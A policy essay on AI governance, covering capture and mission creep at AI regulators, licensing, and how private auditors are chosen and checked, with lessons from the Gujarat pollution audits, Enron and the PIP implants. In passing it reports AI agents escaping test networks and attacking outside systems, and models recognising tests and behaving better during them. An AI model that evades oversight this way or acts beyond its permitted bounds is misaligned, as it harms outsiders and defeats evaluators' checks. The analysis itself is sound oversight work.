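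Public funding lets an overseer hire experts without relying on companies or donors, and it avoids the problem of auditors being paid by their clients. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government, but they do not test whether either reduces capture. One former congressional staffer told them that technical experts sometimes make offices less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. The experts could be preventing mistakes, or they could be bringing the industry's outlook with them. Funding alone also does not give an overseer access to models, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

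Disclosure of meetings helps outsiders notice unequal access, and the 77% figure for the Commission's meetings is known only because officials had to register them. But registration did not make access equal, and it can miss dinners and conversations at conferences. Once a model is on sale, testing institutes could publish each change the developer requested to their report on it, along with their answer, which would be more useful than a list of meetings. Developers may have good reasons to ask for changes, such as correcting an error or removing a dangerous detail, and readers could see whether the institute had corrected its findings or softened them.

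## Do AI regulators outgrow their mandates?

Industry capture usually weakens an overseer. Critics of AI regulation also fear the opposite problem, mission creep, in which an overseer keeps finding new things to regulate until it does work that its founders never authorised and no elected official assigned.

### A test for mission creep

Almost every public body does more after ten years than on its first day, so growth alone is weak evidence that it has outgrown its mandate. A fair test compares what the body does now with the purposes and powers granted in its founding text, then checks who approved any work the text doesn't cover. If a legislature voted for the new work, it enlarged the mandate, perhaps unwisely. The work counts as mandate creep only if the body or a minister added it without a vote.

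The test is harder to apply when no legislature created the body. Paul Winfree, a budget official in Trump's first term, argued in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* that Congress had neither authorised nor funded the American testing institute. "Regulatory agency" was an exaggeration, since the institute had no power to issue orders, but he was right about the missing statute. When the next administration gave the institute the job of guarding American technology against foreign regulation, there was no law to compare the new job with.

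### Why mandates stretch

A vaguely worded mandate is easy to expand. According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, the British government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition could cover both a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and one that gives bad advice about a mortgage.

Many proposals for AI regulators call for flexibility, which can let a regulator outgrow its mandate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recommends a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development in Britain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a narrow bill that leaves technical details such as thresholds and test methods to others. There is a good reason for this flexibility, since a threshold that Parliament writes into law this year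 may be useless next year. But a law can leave measurements flexible while still setting strict limits on the regulator's purposes. It could list the harms the regulator is responsible for, let the regulator update the tests for each, and require a vote to add another harm.

Crises also enlarge mandates. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that governments take new powers in an emergency and give back only some of them afterwards. A law passed after an emergency is more likely to be hasty, but it may still be a good law, because legislators learn from emergencies what existing laws lack.

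Officials also get more blame for harm they allowed than for benefits they blocked. Suppose a model would bring the public £50 million in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs £1 billion. The expected loss is £10 million, so an official should approve it. After an accident, though, a parliamentary committee would ask who approved it. If the official refuses, the people who would have shared the £50 million will probably never find out.

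The European AI Office's complaint channels have a similar bias. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels for reporting suspected violations: one for the public, an anonymous one for whistleblowers and one for companies that build products on another developer's model. A hospital that can't get a useful model because the developer is afraid to sell it in Europe has no violation to report. But politicians do hear such complaints. In 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that fear of catastrophe was holding back the government's plans for AI, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*.

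Finally, officials reuse powers for new ends. In 2008 Poole Borough Council, in the south of England, used a surveillance law to follow a family for about three weeks because it suspected them of lying about their address to get a child into a school. The law's wording let councils use it to detect lesser offences, although many people associated it with terrorism and serious crime. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully, and Parliament later made councils get a magistrate's approval. The American export-control directive against Anthropic in June 2026 may be comparable, since officials used a law on sensitive exports to deal with a jailbreak.

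### What the EU AI Office can do

The test works better on the AI Office than on the testing institutes because the Office has a statute and real powers. The AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the Office, authority over developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These developers must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission says these risks include cyberattacks, disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control or manipulate people, and dangers to fundamental rights.

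The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It would normally begin by demanding documents and information from the developer. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, and the developer has to give it access. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk or, in the worst cases, restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can also fine developers for breaking the rules, refusing access or giving misleading answers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

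So far the AI Office has mostly requested information, and it sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered model safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the requests' title, "Simple request for information", misleading because they were not so simple.

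Responding to the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine such models itself. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a restriction on a model.

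### Has the AI Office outgrown the Act?

The Act plainly covers most of this work. To evaluate models, the Office needs somewhere to test them, and the Act requires the training summaries.

The questions about incidents are less clear-cut. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Several of the summer's incidents began in developers' own tests. If the model was already on sale in Europe, the Commission can ask how its developer controls it. If it was unreleased, the Commission might have to argue that a test counts as real-world testing once the model reaches real systems on the internet. That argument is reasonable, since the agents attacked systems belonging to people outside the tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has maintained that the rules cover a model's whole life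 cycle, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. But the Commission would then be interpreting the limits of its own power, and a developer that disagreed would have to go to court.

Legislators have also expanded the Office's mandate. Under the original Act, the Office could supervise AI systems that a developer built on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, extended its remit to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to the extension, so by the test it is not creep.

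A weaker kind of approval falls between these cases. The Act presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can change this threshold, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object within a set period, normally three months. This procedure is sensible for a number that will soon be out of date, but a low enough threshold would bring dozens of smaller developers under the strictest rules without anyone having voted for it.

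The vaguest part of the mandate is the definition of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale danger, which includes foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". Without any change to the Act's wording, a future Commission might decide that a model which argues persuasively for leaving the EU is harmfully manipulative. The developer could reply that the Act also protects fundamental rights, including free expression. It would probably win, but it might change the model first to avoid the trouble.

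### What limits the AI Office

The Office is part of the Commission, so it can't enlarge its mandate against the Commission's wishes or resist if the Commission wants to enlarge it. The Commission also promotes European technology and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Virkkunen's portfolio includes "tech sovereignty", which means reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology. An American developer that receives a harsh order may suspect that the order has more to do with industrial policy than with safety. The Commission could also go easy on a dangerous American model to protect a trade deal.

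Three groups advise the Office, but none can overrule it. The AI Board represents the member states, and the Office must consult it before evaluating a model. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a systemic risk. An advisory forum brings in companies and civil society, and Uuk reports that in November its members elected one co-chair from each side. At the same meeting, the Office gave updates on its enforcement work, innovation, a cybersecurity action plan and another EU file called the KIDS Act. All this is probably within its remit, because the Commission's 2024 decision creating the Office gave it broad tasks in AI policy. But tasks defined that broadly do little to prevent mandate creep.

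Before the European Commission fines an AI developer, it must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union then has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, meaning it can cancel, reduce or increase it.

An order to take a model off the market gets weaker review. The developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the order on legal grounds, but the judges can't replace it with a milder one, and the order stays in force during the case unless they suspend it. Such an order may hurt a company more than a fine would. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He said the bigger risk for companies is having to stop using a system until they can prove it complies.

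The EU's courts can correct mission creep by annulling a decision if the Commission lacked the legal authority to make it, or used a power for a purpose other than the one set by law. But they have to judge the decision against the legal text, and the words "society as a whole" in that text exclude very little.

### Britain's institute changed direction without a vote

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 with a wide remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* raised concerns about labour markets, public safety, trust in society and international security. It also warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few".

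The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a notice on its *Fourth progress report*. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers thus narrowed the institute's work and moved it closer to policing. The founding text had mentioned malicious use, so the work on crime isn't clearly an expansion of its mandate. But Parliament had no vote on either change, and ministers could also expand the mandate by announcement.

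AISI has gained influence without gaining powers. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to a committee of senior MPs from a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Advising the government is AISI's job, and it stated its uncertainty, but a warning like this can do more than a test report to bring about new powers.

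### The Commons proposal of November 2026

MPs had already proposed such powers on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) finds ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to restrict or halt their deployment. This is Liam Byrne's committee, under a longer name. Its inquiry began on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, after what the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) called "another week of high-profile public friction over AI safety". The committee agreed its report only four weeks later, though it also used evidence from as early as April.

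The House of Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* gives the fullest outline of its plan. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to prove their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A significant change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A new regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. The plan is meant to cover models before release, whereas the EU's Act exempts development.

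The main check is a division of work. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. This is a good defence against the regulator expanding its own mandate, because it could not redefine its job. Ministers could still expand the mandate easily, unless the bill makes them return to Parliament whenever they want to add a risk.

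The committee also thinks that companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence and "with what right of challenge". That principle is right, but neither the report's summary nor the Society's account specifies which court or tribunal would hear a challenge, when it would have to decide or when a suspension would expire. A bill without these details would leave a developer in roughly the position Anthropic was in that June, except that the power would have a clear legal basis.

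The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) offers a rival model. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single AI regulator "to set policy, monitor performance and with the teeth to ensure enforcement". A single regulator is easier for the public to find and makes it harder for companies to play regulators off against each other, but a regulator that sets policy can also widen that policy's scope. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) also object in *AI & Human Rights* that one body for every sector may know too little about how hospitals or law firms use AI.

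Campaigners disagree about whether AISI should become the regulator. ControlAI, a group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, proposes that it should. The Tony Blair Institute would make AISI independent of the government but give it no regulatory powers, because having them might damage its standing as a trusted technical body. The Commons committee's separate regulator avoids this problem. Developers will probably be more open with testers who can't ban their products, but they may become less open once they know the testers' evidence goes to a regulator that can.

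### The case against licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer may not train or release a model until a regulator agrees. If the regulator has only a power to stop, the developer may go ahead unless the regulator objects. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow, because delay blocks every model under licensing but lets every model through under a power to stop. The Commons plan is formally closer to a power to stop, but compulsory assessments before deployment could make it work like a licence.

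Opponents of licensing often point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has licensed American reactors since 1975. In 2012 it approved the construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. NuScale, which designed a new small reactor, reported spending over $500 million and two million hours of work on an application of about 12,000 pages. The agency, which charges applicants by the hour, took around three and a half years to complete the technical review.

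Americans stopped building reactors partly because of the agency, but also because construction costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and gas became cheap. The agency's caution still contributed to deaths, because by most estimates coal kills hundreds of times more people than nuclear power for each unit of electricity. The agency's accident statistics never included those deaths. In 2024, 49 years after the agency opened, Congress properly corrected it by ordering it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

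A review of that length would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5, so a model would be obsolete long before it got its licence. An application costing $500 million would also matter little to the largest developers but put most new ones out of business.

The case for licensing is stronger for open models because, unlike reactors, they can't be shut down once people have copied them. Even then, the regulator should have a deadline for its decision, and the developer should be free to go ahead if the regulator misses it.

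Licensing may also require governments to watch who uses computing power. ControlAI proposes a licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the precision typical of AI training, so the threshold is about 100 chips. Many universities have more than that, and their physicists and biologists would come under rules meant for developers of frontier models.

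Some researchers would put controls in the chips themselves. *The AI regulator's toolbox* describes "chip odometers" that count how much work a chip has done and stop it after a set amount. Designers can protect privacy by hiding users' code and data from the regulator, but a government that could switch off chips to stop a dangerous training run could also switch off a newspaper's or a foreign rival's. Poole council's surveillance of a family shows, on a small scale, that such reuse can seem ordinary to the officials who do it.

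### Weak regulators can still grow

The record so far mostly shows overseers that are too small. The American centre is short of money and staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised AISI pre-release access in 2023. Three years later, AISI still relies on such promises. In January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, partly because European technical standards were not ready.

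This is strong evidence against the claim that AI regulators are already out of control, but weaker evidence about the future, because these bodies are at most three years old and the nuclear agency's worst habits took decades to become obvious. Legislators can also shrink one part of a mandate while enlarging another. The Omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise, and from 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

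*Radical Optionality* proposes a middle course in which governments first acquire the power to gather information, set up secure channels for disclosure, protect whistleblowers, and avoid large barriers to innovation. That would suit Britain, where ministers can't yet make a developer hand over a model or report an accident, and it would give Parliament better evidence for deciding whether a power to stop is necessary. A power to gather information still needs a stated purpose, though, because a government that collects developers' secrets to prevent cyberattacks may later want to use them in cyberattacks of its own.

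## Who checks the private auditors?

Governments that don't want to build a large regulator can make developers hire private auditors instead. Private firms can usually recruit faster than a ministry. Mission creep is also a smaller worry because they can't ban a model. The bigger worry is that whoever chooses and pays an auditor can reward it for leniency.

### Why auditors go easy on clients

Suppose a developer spends £2 million a year on its audit, and two firms can do the work. One often gives clients a failing result, while the other usually finds a few small faults that the client can fix within a week. The developer will probably hire the second firm, without anyone offering a bribe or even discussing what the audit should find. The strict firm misses out on £2 million a year, and its partners can work out that they lost the contract because they were strict.

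Auditors also have reasons to be honest. A firm that approves a dangerous model may damage its reputation, and people harmed by the model may sue. But these threats work only if someone discovers the mistake and can trace it to the auditor. Developers often replace a model within months, so a weakness that an auditor missed or ignored may never be discovered.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, including nuclear power and civil aviation. They expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient so that the company will choose them again. An auditor appointed by a public body also wants to be chosen again, which gives it a reason to do good work. But Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest too, for instance because they also sell consulting. The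 comparison did not measure which systems worked best. An experiment with pollution auditors in India did test what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly pollution audits of many of its dirtiest plants since 1996. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The safeguards looked good on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

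Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and inventing the numbers.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and kept the rest under the old ones.

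Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it. They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover real measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges also made unannounced "back-checks", repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.

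In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the college readings, a measure of how widely those readings vary. They averaged the results for water pollutants (Δ_water) and for air pollutants (Δ_air), and combined them into one score:

Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2

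An auditor whose readings matched the college's exactly scored zero, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

The back-checks showed that auditors under the old rules often lied. For particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

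The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour. The firms still misreported some results under the new rules. They placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

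Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

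The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where readings were slightly above it.

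The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise the bonus. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and back-checks alone would do little if auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency.

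### From chimneys to AI models

Gujarat's old system suggests that licensing AI auditors would not be enough. The state certified its auditors and could decertify them, but they still invented readings for the plants that paid them. An AI law could copy the remedy fairly closely. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat some of the tests without warning.

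Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer firms can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon, and some of them may also work for the developer's rivals. Stein and colleagues suggest that officials appoint auditors from a pool according to their expertise. That is more practical than a lottery, but it gives officials discretion they could abuse.

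Back-checks, in which a second team repeats an auditor's measurements, would also be harder for AI than for pollution in Gujarat. The limit for particulate matter there was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later. The result of an AI test depends much more on the tester's skill. If one team fails in a week to get a dangerous answer that another team gets in an afternoon, the first team may have been lenient or just less able. A second team could still repeat the standard parts of a test, with the same questions and settings, if the developer had to keep the tested version of the model available.

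Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. Similarly, some AI models can recognise a test and behave better during it, though the developer might not know that its model is doing this.

An honest report also changes little unless somebody acts on it. Gujarat's board could cut off a factory's electricity, but the plants it rarely punished hardly changed. The experiment lasted only two years and used money the researchers had raised, so it can't show whether plants and auditors would eventually have found a way around the new rules.

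Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies do much of the work on the most sensitive tests, in which the tester sees some or all of a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public supervision, could check a developer's security and management, and run tests that only require asking the model questions. In a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, public bodies might need hundreds of employees for their share of this work. Stein and colleagues call this a rough estimate, but it suggests that private auditing would save governments less money than its supporters may hope.

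### Enron and the PIP implants

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it other services. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the other work. Enron hid large debts, Andersen approved the accounts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

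Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. As Duflo and colleagues explain, this private non-profit body decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, appoints the board's members and can remove them. Congress also restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit. But companies still pay for their own audits, and Congress did not require them to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of such a rule.

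The board inspects a sample of each large firm's audits, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, and such inspections depend on surprise. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had obtained the board's confidential list of audits to inspect and then revised the paperwork for those audits. One of the staff had worked for the board and brought information with him.

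In Europe, many medical devices need a certificate from a private firm that the manufacturer chooses and pays. One such firm, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the silicone before the inspectors came. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

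The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants unless it had evidence that something was wrong. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had been negligent, until an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that it had. Under rules that the EU adopted in 2017, certifiers must make a surprise visit at least once every five years. A law on AI audits could prevent some of these disputes by stating from the start what the auditor must test for itself.

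### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois audit rule applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, so no developer has had to undergo an audit under the rule yet.

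The developer hires the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat's old system. LegiScan's summary of the law covers the auditor's access to information and the publication of results, but mentions no state body that licenses auditors or can disqualify them. Developers must retain an auditor every year, so a developer that dislikes one year's report can look for a friendlier firm the next year. The state's emergency management agency can issue guidance under the law, and might define "independent" before 2028.

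The audit is also narrow. Each large developer must publish a framework covering how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models and governs itself. The auditor checks compliance with the law's section on these frameworks and adds recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without checking whether those tests could detect a dangerous model. TÜV made a similar mistake when it approved PIP's quality system and never noticed the silicone. An AI auditor could use the recommendations to point out a useless test, but the developer might not hire that auditor again.

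The law has rules on publishing audit results, so developers won't be able to keep the audits entirely to themselves. But it also exempts some information from the state's freedom-of-information law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state's annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

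Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law against a developer that ignores it. Private parties have no right to sue under the law, as Wilson Sonsini points out, so an outsider who suspects that an auditor went easy on its client has to persuade the attorney general to act. Employees may be a better source of evidence than outsiders because they are more likely than anyone else to know what the developer hid from its auditor. The law protects employees who report violations in good faith.

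### California and the White House

Illinois leaves open who is fit to audit an AI developer. Two California bills addressed this differently. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, with the power to withdraw the designation. The developer of a certified model would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries the model caused.

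That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also give them more reason to choose a lenient certifier. If the certifier made a mistake, an injured person might lose a case they would otherwise have won. The attorney general would therefore have to supervise the certifiers closely.

The original version of AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report them for misconduct. A register is cheap, and it would help a developer's critics find out whether an auditor had faced complaints. But enrolment alone proves little about an auditor's skill, and it doesn't change who pays the auditor. Legislators later amended both bills.

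The external audits promised in the White House commitments of 29 September 2026 are voluntary, so a company would not break the law merely by replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one. But a company that falsely tells investors or customers that independent auditors have checked its models may face a claim for deceiving them. The commitments probably can't replace an audit required by Illinois. The state can accept compliance with federal audit rules in place of its own, but only if those rules are at least as strict, according to Morrison Foerster.

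### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let outside "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. These evaluators could notice things an annual audit would miss, such as a test that managers quietly dropped before a launch, and could talk to engineers who would not write to an auditor.

Embedded evaluators may also grow too close to the people they watch. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks. These examiners were public employees with legal powers. An evaluator who works inside an AI developer by invitation is in a weaker position, because the developer can end the arrangement.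 Embedded evaluators would be much more useful if someone other than the developer paid them and they had a written right to take concerns to a regulator without the developer's consent.

Some non-profit evaluators take no payment from developers. METR, which is to review AISI's July incident, has relied on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Not charging developers removes the most obvious reward for leniency, but METR still needs them to let it test their models.

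Developers can attach conditions to the access they give auditors. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the report. Readers could take that into account, but they couldn't know what METR might have written otherwise. Stein and colleagues advise auditors to be open about their clients and funding. Auditors should be equally open about their terms of access, including how long they had the model, what they could see of its inner workings, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing.

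### When a private test harms outsiders

Private evaluators can also cause damage. In 2026 AI models entered outside companies' systems during tests run with Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for developers. AISI's tests in July caused similar trouble, but MPs can question the minister responsible for AISI. Victims of a private test mostly have to rely on the courts.

If an AI agent escapes from a simulated network and copies an online shop's customer files, the shop could sue the contractor that ran the test, the developer that supplied the model, or both. It would normally have to prove that the defendant's carelessness caused its loss. The contractor might argue that the developer hadn't warned it what the model could do, and the developer might reply that the contractor had left the network open. Their contract may settle which of them pays in the end, but it can't take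 away the shop's right to sue.

The shop could still lose. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, such as the cost of checking a computer system after a break-in. Victims can also sue under the main federal hacking law, but it is aimed at intentional access. If the testers thought the agent was attacking a simulation, their intent would be hard to prove.

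The contractor that controls the test network can usually prevent such accidents most cheaply, so it makes sense to hold it responsible. But a small contractor that causes $100 million in damage will go bankrupt long before it has paid. A better rule would make the developer and the contractor jointly liable to outsiders, and require the contractor to carry insurance. The insurer would then have a reason to ask, before the test starts, whether the network is really closed.

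Strict liability could also drive universities and non-profits out of the most dangerous tests, because they couldn't afford the insurance. The law could cap liability for testers that follow published precautions and leave the developer to pay the rest, since the developer expects to profit from the model.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that private firms regulate AI developers as well as audit them. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies their plan would cover. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write good rules for AI, and that developers lack the democratic authority to decide which risks everyone else should run.

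They would therefore have the government set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leave the methods to private regulators. A regulator would get a licence if it could show that its methods achieved the outcome. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could set requirements, monitor the developer and collect fines. Developers could choose and switch regulators.

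Their example for frontier models is the danger that terrorists use one to make biological weapons. A group of experts would license testing companies that could give "high confidence" that a model was safe from such misuse. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their standard as they learned more. A testing company could hold licences from several countries, so a developer might satisfy all of them through one company while each country kept its own standards.

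The plan has advantages. Testing would become a business that attracts engineers and investors, and governments could supervise five or ten regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies. Regulators would also have a reason to expose competitors that cheat.

One objection to private regulators is that developers would choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark reply that the regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because one that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. They admit that regulators might help developers cheat, and that the plan fails if governments do not supervise the regulators properly. They cite as warnings the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's 737 MAX, where the aviation authority's oversight was badly underfunded.

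Hadfield and Clark's reply is convincing where the government can count the bad outcomes. Car accidents are common, so a regulator whose clients' cars crash too often would soon stand out. But biological attacks are so rare that a lax regulator could have a perfect record for years. The government would have to judge the quality of the regulator's tests instead, which takes the technical skill that governments are said to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need to hire more experts.

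There may also be too few developers for a healthy market. If only a handful of companies build frontier models, losing one client could ruin a regulator, which will make it hard for regulators to be strict. Hadfield and Clark recognise that competition might fail when only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

| Arrangement | Who licenses auditors and can remove them | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
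|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Pollution control board | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, experiment | Pollution control board | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges |
| US public companies since 2002 | Accounting oversight board | The company | The company | Accounting oversight board |
| Illinois AI audits from 2028 | None named in LegiScan's summary | The developer | The developer | None named in the summary |
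| Regulatory markets | Government | The developer | The developer | Government |

In the table, only the Gujarat experiment has an arrangement where the audited company neither chooses nor pays its auditor. A government could make the same change to regulatory markets without giving up competition. It would assign each developer a licensed regulator, repeat some of the regulator's tests without warning, and give more work to regulators whose findings held up, so that they would compete on accuracy.

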